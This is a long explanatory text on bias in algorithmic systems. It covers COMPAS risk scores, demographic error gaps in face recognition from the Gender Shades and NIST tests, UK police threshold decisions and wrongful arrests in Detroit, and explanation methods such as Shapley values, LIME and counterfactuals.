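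Chouldechova found that among people with no new arrest, the odds of a medium or high score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. Adjusting for age, sex, past offences and the seriousness of the charge reduced the ratio to 1.72. The remaining gap could come from other items on the questionnaire, such as housing or friends, or from base rates that still differ among otherwise similar defendants. Northpointe keeps the formula secret, so it is hard to tell which.

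Explanation is more useful when a score has a fault that its statistics do not reveal. The score that gives every white defendant a 20% risk is calibrated for both races, so nobody could detect its fault from scores and outcomes alone. But anyone who could see how it used its inputs would notice that a white defendant's criminal record made no difference to the score.

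## Face recognition and the images it learns from

Hiring models and risk scores often learn from unreliable labels. In face recognition, a label only records who is in a photograph, and it is usually correct. But most systems wrongly match photographs of two different people far more often in some groups than in others. Researchers have looked for the cause mainly in the photographs that developers train systems on and those that the systems later compare.

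### How a network compares two faces

A face recognition program first finds the face in a photograph. A neural network then converts the face into a list of numbers, much as an embedding model does with a resume. The program compares the lists from two photographs and computes a similarity score. If the score reaches a chosen threshold, the program reports that the photographs show the same person.

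To train the network, developers need several photographs each of many people. An influential early collection, Labeled Faces in the Wild, took faces from Yahoo! news stories, whose captions supplied the names. A later one, MS-Celeb-1M, has ten million images of about 100,000 public figures. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, training works roughly as follows. The computer runs two photographs through the network, then adjusts the network's parameters, usually tens of millions of numbers, to raise the similarity score if the photographs show the same person and lower it if they don't. Eventually, the network produces similar lists of numbers for photographs of one person, despite changes in lighting, angle or age, and very different lists for photographs of different people.

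The trained network can then compare people who were not in the training collection, which is how nearly everyone uses it. But it can only use the kinds of facial differences that helped it tell apart the people in that collection.

In face recognition, a false positive, or false match, occurs when the score for photographs of two different people reaches the threshold. A false negative occurs when the score for two photographs of the same person falls below it. Raising the threshold reduces false positives and increases false negatives.

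### Why strangers in a scarce group get high scores

The Federation of American Scientists gives the extreme example of a network whose training photographs include only one Black person. The network would probably learn to associate dark skin with that person. This works perfectly on the training photographs, but the network would give high similarity scores to Black strangers, because training never adjusted it to tell two Black people apart.

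A milder shortage has a milder effect of the same kind, but counting people understates the shortage. Suppose a collection has 90 people from group A and ten from group B. There are 4,005 possible pairs of people within group A but only 45 within group B. If training picks pairs at random, group B has 10% of the people but supplies about 1% of the same-group pairs. The 900 mixed pairs teach the network to tell members of B from members of A, which doesn't help it tell two strangers from B apart. The lists of numbers that represent group B's faces therefore end up close together.

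If a face recognition system gives pairs of strangers in one group even slightly higher similarity scores, it can produce many more false matches in that group, because developers set the match threshold so high that strangers rarely reach it. Suppose strangers' scores follow a bell curve, and the threshold is four standard deviations above the average. About one pair of strangers in 32,000 will reach it. If one group's average is one standard deviation higher, about one pair in 740 in that group will reach it, or 43 times as many.

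### Three tasks that people often confuse

| Task | What the system does | Example of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Gender classification | Labels one photograph "male" or "female" | The software labels a woman as a man |
| Verification | Compares two photographs to check a claimed identity | A phone unlocks for a stranger |
| Identification | Compares one photograph with a whole database | A search returns someone who only resembles the suspect |

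Face recognition systems compare faces, while a gender classifier sorts a single photograph into one of two fixed categories it has learned. The classifier's errors are therefore weak evidence of how well a system compares faces. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) complained in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, a study by the US standards agency NIST, that people had widely cited tests of gender classifiers as evidence about face recognition.

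Verification and identification often use the same kind of comparison, but identification may repeat it for every photograph in the database. At one false match per 32,000 comparisons, a search of a million photographs would return about 30 false matches. The owner of a large database therefore usually needs a higher threshold than a phone maker does.

### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) is the best-known test of gender classifiers. Test collections at the time contained mostly white or light-skinned people. Labeled Faces in the Wild, for example, was 77.5% male and 83.5% white by one estimate. A system could therefore score well overall while doing badly on everyone else.

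Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced collection from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They picked these countries partly because their parliaments had many women. A dermatologist classified each person's skin on a six-point scale, and the researchers counted the three lightest types as lighter and the rest as darker. In April and May 2017, they tested services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The table gives the share of each group that the services misclassified.

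| | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

The services correctly classified 88% to 94% of the people in the test. Darker-skinned women were 21% of those people but accounted for at least 61% of each service's errors.

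Image quality can't be the main explanation for the gap. The European parliaments' photographs tended to be sharper, so Buolamwini and Gebru checked the results for the 437 South Africans, whose photographs had consistent lighting and poses. This group included 91 lighter-skinned people. The services still misclassified 24% to 36% of the darker-skinned women, and at most 1.6% of lighter-skinned people of either sex.

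The test could not show whether skin tone itself was the cause. Buolamwini and Gebru warned that darker skin might go along with face shapes, or with ways of presenting gender, that were rare in the companies' training photographs. None of the companies had described its training data. Grother and colleagues report that IBM later examined its own classifier and found that skin type alone made very little difference.

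IBM released a better classifier, and Microsoft quickly improved its results for Black women by balancing its training data, according to the Federation of American Scientists. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test and found that overall error rates had fallen by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points for the three companies in the first audit. It also tested services from Amazon and Kairos, which misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women, respectively.

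This suggests that naming companies publicly made them act. But nobody had run the earlier test on Amazon or Kairos, so their services might have been improving too. The three named companies also knew which photographs the auditors had used, so they could have tuned their services to those photographs.

### NIST's 2019 study

The largest body of evidence on face recognition itself comes from NIST. Grother and colleagues tested 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from US mugshots, visa applications, applications for immigration benefits, and border crossings. Only the mugshots had records of race. For the rest, the researchers used country of birth instead, and limited the comparison to 24 countries with little long-distance immigration.

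They kept one threshold for everybody, as real systems do. Many academic studies instead adjust the threshold for each group until the false positive rates are equal and then compare false negatives, which hides any difference in false positives.

False positive rates often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, whereas false negative rates usually varied by a factor of less than 3. In the high-quality application photographs, false positives were most common among people from East Africa, West Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. In the mugshots, they were most common among American Indians. Women had two to five times as many false positives as men, and children and old people had more than middle-aged adults.

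A number of algorithms from Chinese developers did not produce the usual excess of false matches for East Asian faces, and some produced fewer for them than for white faces. Every algorithm processed the same photographs, so the cameras and faces cannot explain why the excess depended on who built the algorithm. The most likely reason is that Chinese developers train on more East Asian faces. A 2011 study had found the same pattern, with Western algorithms doing better on white faces and East Asian algorithms on East Asian ones.

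The evidence is indirect, because NIST does not know what the companies trained on and did not try to establish causes. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that East Asian faces are naturally harder to tell apart. Some developers supplied search algorithms with no detectable difference in false positives between groups, so a large gap isn't inevitable.

False negatives depended more on the photograph. In the mugshots, Black people had the lowest false negative rate of any group. In the border photographs, which officers take quickly and in varying conditions, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher rates. Police photograph suspects under standards that NIST began developing in the 1990s with both dark and light skin in mind. These standards probably explain much of the reversal, although the two collections contain different people, and the time between photographs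 may also have affected the mugshot results.

### The latest results

NIST still tests new algorithms and last updated the table in its *FRTE Demographics* on 5 March 2025. The table's false positive figures come from pairs of high-quality portraits of different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. The most accurate algorithm falsely matched about one pair in 15,000 among Eastern European men aged 35 to 50, and about one in 50 among West African women over 65. The exact rates differ by a factor of 358, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Across the ten most accurate algorithms, West Africans had on average 23 times as many false matches as Eastern Europeans, and women had 4.6 times as many as men.

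Grother (2026) gave similar figures in a June 2026 talk, *Face Recognition*, for a 2023 algorithm made by the company Innovatrics. It falsely matched about one pair in 72 among Nigerian women over 65 and one in 16,000 among Polish men aged 20 to 35. Database searches can have similar gaps. With one search algorithm, about one search in 16 for an East Asian woman mistakenly returned another East Asian woman, compared with about one in 1,300 for Eastern European men.

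The most extreme ratios need some caution because they compare small, narrowly defined groups, so chance affects them more. Also, if an official files a visa photograph under the wrong name, a correct match will count as a false one, and this may happen more often in some countries. Brendan Klare, chief scientist of a face recognition company, told the Federation of American Scientists that the gap between racial groups in practice is only about 1.5-fold. His company has an interest in a low figure, and the Federation does not give the data behind it. Filing errors would affect every algorithm tested on the same photographs, so they can't explain why some algorithms have much larger gaps than others.

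Whether the gap in error rates between groups is shrinking depends on how one measures it. If the error rate falls from 2% to 1% for men and from 4% to 2% for women, the difference halves from two percentage points to one, but the rate for women is still twice the rate for men. The Federation of American Scientists compared successive versions of leading companies' algorithms and found that some companies had reduced both the difference and the ratio within two or three years. Others had reduced only the difference, and in some cases the ratio had grown.

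### Experiments on the causes

NIST's tests compare finished algorithms, which differ in many ways. To find out what causes a gap, researchers have tried to change or equalise one thing at a time.

Researchers can train a face recognition network on equal numbers of people from each demographic group, and they often use the BUPT-BalancedFace dataset to do this. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) describes the dataset as having over 1.3 million images of more than 28,000 people, balanced between Caucasian, African, Asian and Indian faces. But later analysis found that the Asian and Indian faces consistently appeared larger in the images, so a network trained on them would still see different groups under different conditions.

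*Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy* (2021) tested a network trained on a gender-balanced set of images. On all three test collections, the network still distinguished photographs of the same person from photographs of different people less clearly for women than for men. According to the Federation of American Scientists, other experiments have found that balanced training leaves gaps between races, and that a less balanced set sometimes gives fairer results.

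Real photographs of different groups also differ in cameras, poses and backgrounds. To avoid these differences, *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023) used 10,200 generated faces, arranged in 48,000 pairs. Generated faces have no true identity, so people judged whether each pair showed the same person, as part of 555,000 annotations. Three academic recognition models were less accurate on Black and East Asian faces than on white ones.

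Differences in how countries photograph people are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. But the comparison was between racial groups, which differ in face shape as well as skin tone, so it doesn't show that skin tone matters on its own. The correct answers also came from human judges, and people tend to be worse at recognising faces of other races.

In *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem*, Bhatta, Albiero and colleagues (2022) changed the test photographs without changing the networks. When they chose images in which hair covered men's and women's faces to a similar extent, the gap in accuracy between men and women largely disappeared. This happened with two algorithms, and for both white and African-American faces. Beards are part of the reason for the gap, because they make men look more different from one another.

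An earlier study, *Is Face Recognition Sexist?* (2020), also attributed most of women's false negatives to hairstyles. It attributed their false positives mainly to biology, because women's faces vary less in size and shape, and concluded that training sets were largely not responsible. The result from the gender-balanced network supports that conclusion. Still, some false positives may be avoidable, since a network with better training might make more use of the differences between women's faces.

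**Lighting and cameras.** In a laboratory study that Grother and colleagues summarise, Cook and colleagues photographed 525 volunteers with several devices and modelled how similarity scores varied with skin reflectance, age, height and other factors. Photographs of the same person looked markedly different from one device to another, and comparisons between two photographs of the same volunteer produced lower scores for those who identified as Black. According to NIST, underexposure of dark skin can lower these scores, as can a camera not adjusted for a very tall or very short person.

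Better photographs mostly fix false negatives. Grother and colleagues describe another study, by Krishnapriya and colleagues, in which differences between African-American and white people shrank in higher-quality mugshots. But African Americans in that study had fewer false negatives than white people and roughly ten times as many false positives. NIST also found large gaps in false positives among its best portraits. Very poor images can add more false positives, because shrinking a face to 32 by 24 pixels can give strangers a high similarity score.

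### Why balanced data has not closed the gap

Unequal training data is the best-supported cause of racial gaps in false positives. The main evidence is that the excess of false positives for East Asian faces depends on where the developer is based. There is also good evidence that poor photography causes gaps in false negatives, and that hair causes much of the gap between men and women. There is little evidence that skin tone matters apart from its effect on how well a camera captures a face.

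Balancing the training set can address only the first of these. It doesn't improve the lighting at a border crossing or change how much of a face hair hides.

Even with equal numbers of photographs from each group, the network may not get equally useful examples of each. *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories* (2025) argues that a network learns much more from some photographs of a group than from others. In the paper, balancing the data by continuous scores instead of fixed racial categories reduced two measures of bias. Broad categories can also hide shortages. A collection may have plenty of "Asian" faces but few Vietnamese ones, or plenty of Black Americans but few East Africans.

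Many commercial developers probably train on huge collections of internet images, which are hard to balance by race because they rarely come with reliable information about it. Companies keep the collections private, so outsiders can't check the balance. Developers have also had little incentive to fix the problem. In 2019 Grother and colleagues wrote that companies entering NIST's tests mainly tried to reduce false negatives for everyone, and that NIST planned to start reporting results in a way that would push them to equalise false positives.

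Finally, partly correcting the scores can still leave a large gap in false matches. In the bell-curve example, strangers in group B scored one standard deviation too high and had 43 times as many false matches. If better training data removed half that score difference, group B would still have about seven times as many.

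## Match thresholds and the police use of face searches

When strangers in one group get slightly higher similarity scores, the threshold determines how many of them the software reports as matches. Police in Britain had to choose a threshold after tests showed that their national face search had much higher error rates for some groups than for others.

Police use face searches to identify people in pictures from CCTV, phones, doorbell cameras and social media. An officer submits a picture, and the software compares it with the Police National Database, which has about 19 million photographs taken when police detained people. Forces run about 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025).

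### How the laboratory tested the search

The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, to test the search algorithm made by the company Cognitec. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (National Physical Laboratory, 2025), published that December, describes the test. The researchers used photographs of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets. They added a police-style portrait of each volunteer to about 180,000 real custody images, with roughly equal numbers of Asian, Black and white women and men.

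They then ran 3,513 searches for volunteers whose portraits were in the database, to see how often the software found them. In another 3,914 searches they left out the volunteer's own portrait, so any match was wrong. These searches give the false positive identification rate:

$$\text{FPIR} = \frac{\text{searches for an absent person that return a match}}{\text{all searches for an absent person}}$$

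At a threshold of 0.8, 2.7% of searches for a person who was not in the database returned a match. Each search makes about 180,000 comparisons, and only about one comparison in 6.7 million produced a false match. The real database is more than 100 times as large, so a search there has many more chances to produce a false match at the same threshold.

With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches, but it would also return a candidate in every search for someone who was not in the database.

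### What the threshold changes

| Threshold | Correct matches, all volunteers | Correct matches, Black volunteers | False positives, all volunteers | False positives, white women | False positives, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 86.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 96.8% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 99.2% | 2.7% | 0.1% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 99.5% | 13.1% | 3.2% | 38.5% |
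| 0.70 | 99.8% | 99.8% | 32.6% | 14.9% | 71.6% |

At a match threshold of 0.9 there are no false positives, and so no disparity in them. At 0.8, the false positive rate for Black women is about 100 times the rate for white women. At 0.7 it is about five times as high, but the lower threshold isn't fairer, because the difference between the two rates grows from about 10 percentage points to 57. At 0.7, most searches for a Black woman who isn't in the database return somebody else.

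The 100-fold ratio is also imprecise. White women account for about 800 of the searches, so a rate of 0.1% is roughly one false positive. The existence of a racial gap is much more certain. At a threshold of 0.8, the false positive rate was 0.04% for white volunteers, 4.0% for Asian volunteers and 5.5% for Black volunteers, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

The average for Black volunteers combines very different rates for men and women. At that threshold, Black men had a rate of 0.4%, compared with 5.3% for Asian men. Volunteers aged 42 or over had a rate of 0.1%, compared with 5.2% for those in their twenties.

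At the strict setting of 0.9, the software missed 8.1% of the people it should have found, and it missed Black volunteers more often (13.1%) than white (8.7%) or Asian (2.1%) volunteers. A missed match may let a guilty person escape and leave the victim's case unsolved. It may also leave a missing or dead person unidentified, because police use the same search for that work.

On these photographs, a threshold of 0.85 looks like a good compromise. Raising it from 0.8 would lose about 16 correct matches in every 1,000 searches for someone in the database, and would avoid about 25 wrong ones in every 1,000 searches for someone who isn't. However, the volunteers' photographs were mostly sharp and taken from the front. A blurred CCTV image usually gets a lower score even when the right person is in the database, so a strict threshold would lose more correct matches in police searches than it did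 in the test.

### How often a match would be wrong

An officer looking at a match needs to know how likely it is to be wrong. That also depends on how often the people police search for are in the database. Suppose half of them are. In 1,000 searches for Black women at a threshold of 0.7, the software would correctly match about 499 of the 500 who are in the database. It would also return a match for 358 of the 500 who aren't, so 42% of the matches would be wrong.

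The next table repeats this calculation using the laboratory's rates.

| Group and threshold | Wrong matches if half are in the database | Wrong matches if a tenth are in the database |
|---|---|---|
| White women, 0.8 | 0.1% | 1% |
| Black women, 0.8 | 9% | 47% |
| White women, 0.7 | 13% | 57% |
| Black women, 0.7 | 42% | 87% |

The same similarity score can therefore be strong evidence in one search and weak evidence in another. Police can't know beforehand whether an unknown suspect is in the database, so they have good reason to look for other evidence even when the score is high.

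### Whose pictures police search

A wrong match harms someone whose photograph is in the database, usually someone from the same group as the person in the submitted picture. The number of people harmed in each group therefore depends on whose pictures police submit as well as on the algorithm.

To compare the two effects, the National Physical Laboratory counted the top-ranked wrong matches at a threshold of 0.7. When it gave equal weight to searches for each group, Black women made up 37% of the wrong matches and white men 4%. It then weighted the searches to reflect whom police in England and Wales arrest.

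| Group | Share of searches, if they follow arrests | Share of wrong top matches |
|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 1% | 4% |
| Asian men | 7% | 27% |
| Black women | 1% | 9% |
| Black men | 9% | 16% |
| White women | 13% | 14% |
| White men | 69% | 29% |

White men are now the largest group among the wrong matches because police search for so many of them. The researchers concluded that the mix of people searched for can matter more than the algorithm's bias.

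The algorithm still contributes to the disparity, since Black women's share of the wrong matches is about nine times their share of the searches. Black people are 4% of the population of England and Wales, about 10% of those arrested and 25% of the wrong matches in this calculation. The increase from 4% to 10% comes from arrests and would remain with an unbiased algorithm, while most of the increase from 10% to 25% comes from the algorithm.

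The exact shares would differ in practice because the test database, unlike the real one, had equal numbers from each group. The real database contains people whom police have detained, so heavier policing of a group also puts more of its members at risk of a wrong match.

### Police chiefs raise the threshold, then lower it

The Home Office received the laboratory's draft findings in March 2024, and ministers learned of the bias that October, according to *Police* (Jones, 2026), a parliamentary answer by the policing minister, Sarah Jones. The public did not find out until December 2025, and the data protection regulator had heard only the week before. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (Information Commissioner's Office, 2025), the regulator said it was disappointing to have heard so late, given its regular contact with the Home Office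 and the police.

Police had already tried a higher threshold by then. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, reconstructed what happened from internal documents of the National Police Chiefs' Council. Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, and the council ordered a higher threshold. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the change the following month. The council acknowledged in its documents that the higher threshold had greatly reduced the bias, but said it had made the search much less useful.

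The 56% and 14% figures combine right and wrong matches, so the fall between them doesn't show how many useful leads police lost. If police pictures were as good as the volunteers' photographs, most of the lost matches would have been wrong, since even the strictest setting in the test found 91.9% of the people it should have. With poor CCTV stills, many could have been right. To find out, police would have to check which of the lost matches later proved correct.

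The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police now use. But the Home Office said that the algorithm finds a true match in over 99% of searches at the setting police use. In the laboratory's table, this rate is 97.4% at 0.85 and 99.0% at 0.8, which suggests a threshold of about 0.8 or lower. At such a threshold, the false positive rate for Black women is at least 9.9%. The Home Office described the problem as a higher chance of wrongly including some groups "in a limited set of circumstances".

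In another parliamentary answer, given in March, Jones (2026) explained that a chief constable sets the threshold for every force on the council's behalf, and that the Home Office issues no guidance on it. A senior police officer therefore decides how to balance missed suspects against wrong matches, and the people harmed by a wrong match have no say.

### A replacement with less of a trade-off

The Home Office has bought another algorithm, from the company Idemia. *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (National Physical Laboratory, 2025) describes the laboratory's test of it on the same volunteers. Idemia's scores use a different scale. At any threshold from 3052 to 3981, the software found everyone it should have and returned no wrong matches.

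The new algorithm's error rates can still differ between groups at other settings. When the researchers lowered the threshold until 5% of searches for an absent person returned a match, the rate was 8.2% for people in their twenties and 2.8% for those aged 42 or over. They found no significant difference by race or sex. When they raised the threshold until the software missed 5% of the people it should have found, it missed 7.5% of Black volunteers, 4.8% of white volunteers and 2.6% of Asian volunteers.

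The new algorithm is a large improvement. With the old one, even at its best settings, police had to accept either wrong matches or missed ones, while the new one avoided both on the same pictures. But it could still make errors in use. Only about 590 of the searches for an absent person were for Black women, so a true error rate of up to about 0.5% could plausibly have produced no errors in the test. Those searches also involved just 60 women, which makes the estimate even less certain. Worse pictures or a far larger database could also narrow the range of thresholds that works for everyone.

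Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), asked the Home Secretary whether police would have to use only the settings without significant bias. Even with a better algorithm, police can choose a threshold that produces more leads, as the council's reversal in 2024 shows. In late March 2026 Jones said that police would test the new system in the coming months before any decision on introducing it nationally.

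### From a match to an arrest

The Home Office's main defence of the existing system is that the software makes no decisions. A trained operator looks at the possible matches, and an investigator reviews any that the operator accepts. Both must treat a match as intelligence, meaning a lead to follow up, and look for other evidence before acting.

These checks could prevent most of the harm, but the laboratory did not test them. They are also harder than they sound. A wrong match will often look convincing, because the software has searched a huge collection for the faces most like the one in the picture. And an investigator may defer to the software, as people given biased hiring recommendations did.

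The case of Robert Williams in Detroit, which Kashmir Hill reported in *Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm* (The New York Times, 2020), shows how the checks can fail. In October 2018 a man stole watches worth about $3,800 from a shop. An investigator at a security firm watched the shop's video and sent a copy to the police. The following March, a Michigan State Police examiner searched a collection of 49 million photographs for matches to a still from the video, and the search returned an old driving licence photograph of Williams. The examiner's report to Detroit police carried a warning in capital letters that it was not a positive identification and did not justify an arrest.

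Detroit police put Williams's photograph in a line-up of six and showed it to the security investigator, who picked him out. She had not seen the theft, only the same video. In January 2020 officers arrested Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. They had not checked where he was at the time of the theft. He later found a video he had posted online on the evening of the theft while driving home from work.

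The line-up added little new evidence because it mostly repeated the search. The software had picked Williams because he resembled the man in the video, and anyone asked which of six people looked most like that man would tend to choose him for the same reason. His phone records, his fingerprints or a witness from the shop could have given police information that did not come from the picture.

Even a witness who met the offender may not catch a false match, because a line-up built around a look-alike is hard for any witness. In February 2023 Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for robbery and carjacking. A face search had returned her photograph from a 2015 arrest. Unlike the investigator in Williams's case, the victim had met the robbers, but still picked the same photograph out of a line-up. Prosecutors dropped the case about a month after the arrest.

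Detroit settled Williams's lawsuit in June 2024. Under the settlement, its police may no longer arrest someone on a face search alone, or go straight from a search to a line-up without other reliable evidence linking the person to the crime. The second rule is probably more important, because officers in both cases could have said they were relying on a witness as well as the software.

### What the British inspectors found

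After publishing the test results, the government asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces use face searches and whether the bias had affected anyone. The report came out in November 2026. Some investigators did not know that a match was only intelligence, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises Guardian coverage. Others knew but did not always look for enough further evidence. In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on a match that they took inappropriate action.

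The inspectors also found that officers had submitted pictures that were blurred or showed several faces, which makes the results less reliable. Forces had kept custody photographs that they should have deleted, so people who should not have been in the database could be wrongly matched. The algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

Police ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, according to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software. If that share is comparable with the council's earlier figures, police were getting possible matches even more often than before they briefly raised the threshold.

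The findings weaken the Home Office's defence, though they do not show that the checks usually fail. Ben Russell, who leads on face recognition for the National Police Chiefs' Council, said the police remained committed to using the technology ethically and proportionately, and welcomed the inspectors' recognition of its possibilities.

The inspectors called for a clearer law. A week earlier, the government had promised one in *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (Home Office, 2026), with an independent body that can monitor police use and enforce standards.

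### Whether a wrongful arrest shows racial bias

Williams and Woodruff are both Black. In Britain, police wrongly arrested an Asian man in January 2026 after a face search, according to POST, Parliament's science and technology office. The Joint Committee on Human Rights refers to a Guardian report about an Asian man arrested for a burglary 100 miles away. Campaigners often cite such cases as examples of biased software, and software bias may well have contributed to them.

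A single wrong match can't establish that a face search algorithm is racially biased. Any face search sometimes returns the wrong person, whatever the person's race. Most people in Detroit are Black, so most wrong matches there would probably involve Black people even if the algorithm's error rates were equal across races. A stricter threshold might have prevented a particular wrong match even if race didn't cause it. Showing bias requires comparing groups, such as by the number of wrong matches or wrongful arrests per 1,000 searches for members of each.

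Police rarely have the records for such a comparison. Wilding and Boffey found that, as of November 2025, British forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, but that nobody knew how many people police had questioned after a wrong match. Jasleen Chaggar of the campaign group Big Brother Watch said after the inspection that police were not logging their use of face searches, so people could become suspects without learning why. If the case file does not mention the search, a wrongful arrest looks like an investigator's mistake, and nobody will count it as a software error.

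## Tracing a prediction back to its inputs

To repair a system that treats two groups differently, a developer needs to know which inputs produce the difference. A defendant or job applicant may want to know which inputs decided their own case. The three main ways to find out are to use a model simple enough to read, to divide a score among the inputs (feature attribution), and to find the smallest change to the inputs that would have altered the result (counterfactual explanation). All three work best when each input means something by itself, such as a defendant's past conviction or an applicant's college. They are less useful for face recognition, where the inputs are pixels.

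### Models that people can read

Kentucky's bail checklist is a readable model, because anyone can see how many points each item adds and object to them.

Other readable models are short lists of rules. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, give an example produced by a program called CORELS. It predicts an arrest for men aged 19 or 20, for people aged 21 or 22 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everybody else it predicts no arrest. They don't recommend using it, but its faults are easy to find. It predicts an arrest for a 20-year-old man with no prior offences but not for a woman of the same age with three.

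Rudin and colleagues cite studies in which simple models predicted rearrest about as well as complicated ones, so making a model readable seems to reduce accuracy only slightly in this field. Face recognition is different, because nobody has written a checklist that can do it. A readable model can still be unfair. If it adds points for past arrests, uneven policing will raise some people's scores.

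### Dividing a score among its inputs

Many models are too complicated to read, and companies keep others secret. Feature attribution only requires running the model. Software changes the inputs and records what happens to the output.

Suppose a risk model gives these scores, depending on whether a defendant has many prior convictions and lives in a certain postcode.

| Many prior convictions | Certain postcode | Score |
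|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.1 |
| Yes | No | 0.3 |
| No | Yes | 0.2 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.5 |

A defendant with both features scores 0.4 higher than a defendant with neither. One way to divide this rise between the features is to add them one at a time. Adding the convictions first raises the score by 0.2, and the postcode then raises it by another 0.2. In the opposite order, the postcode adds 0.1 and the convictions add 0.3. A feature's Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing out the gains of a group, is its average contribution over all possible orders. This gives the convictions (0.2 + 0.3)/2 = 0.25 and the postcode (0.2 + 0.1)/2 = 0.15, which add up to 0.4.

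For any number of inputs, the share of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all inputs, $S$ is a set of inputs that doesn't include $i$, and $v(S)$ is the score when only the inputs in $S$ are present. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $i$. With two inputs, it is always one half.

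SHAP, a widely used method, applies this formula to machine learning models. With 20 inputs there are more than a million combinations, so SHAP software usually estimates the shares or uses a shortcut for a particular type of model. Most models also can't run with an input missing, so SHAP fills the gap with values from other people's records and averages the results. The shares therefore depend on whose records it uses. For example, a defendant's postcode may raise their score when the records come from the whole county but make no difference when they come from the defendant's neighbours.

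LIME, another common method, makes many altered copies of a case and runs them through the model. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the outputs, giving more importance to the copies most like the original. The weights are the explanation. In the example, if all four combinations count equally, LIME gives the convictions 0.25 and the postcode 0.15, the same as the Shapley values. If it leaves out the person with neither feature, who is least like the defendant, it gives them 0.30 and 0.20, which add up to more than the whole rise. Both results describe the same model correctly, so the explanation depends partly on the settings the user chooses.

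### The smallest change that would alter the result

A counterfactual explanation identifies a change to the inputs that would have changed the result, rather than dividing up the score. The Kentucky defendant described earlier had 13 points from a pending case and three other items. One more point, for having no verified means of support, brought the total to the minimum for "high risk". A counterfactual explanation might be that proof of a means of support would have lowered the result to "moderate".

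That is useful, because the defendant may be able to provide the proof. But the missing proof added only one point, while the pending case added seven. A counterfactual identifies a change that would have been enough to alter the result, and that change may not involve the input that mattered most. Removing any of the other four items would also have lowered the result to "moderate", so a company that has to pick one could pick the one that embarrasses it least.

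A counterfactual that changes only the name on a resume amounts to a paired test. Counterfactuals can also show whether a mistake in someone's file affected the outcome. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) describes how Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner, was denied parole after someone entered incorrect data for his COMPAS score. He noticed the error only afterwards, and could not get the decision changed because he could not show that the error had affected his score. With the formula, he could have recalculated the score using the correct answer.

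### Comparing shares between groups

One defendant's attribution can't show that a model treats a group worse, but attributions for thousands of defendants can help find the cause. Each person's Shapley shares add up to the difference between that person's score and a common starting point, so the differences between two groups' average shares add up to the gap between their average scores. The numbers in this table are invented.

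| Input | Average share, group A | Average share, group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior convictions | +0.03 | +0.01 | 0.02 |
| Postcode | +0.05 | −0.03 | 0.08 |
| Age | +0.01 | +0.01 | 0.00 |
| Total | +0.09 | −0.01 | 0.10 |

Postcode accounts for four-fifths of the gap, so it is the first input to investigate as a proxy. As with the words on resumes, the next step is to check whether postcode predicts rearrest among people from the same group. Even if it does, the link might reflect where police patrol.

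*Biased Models Have Biased Explanations* (2020) applies SHAP to ProPublica's COMPAS data in a similar way. The researchers couldn't run COMPAS itself, so they trained a substitute, with an AUC of 0.83, to predict which defendants had received a low score. They then calculated SHAP values for each input, including race, and made a second race column by shuffling the values among the defendants. The shuffled column contains no information about anyone's race, so it shows how much credit an input can get by chance. However, the SHAP values describe the substitute, which only partly matched COMPAS.

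### A two-input model that matched COMPAS

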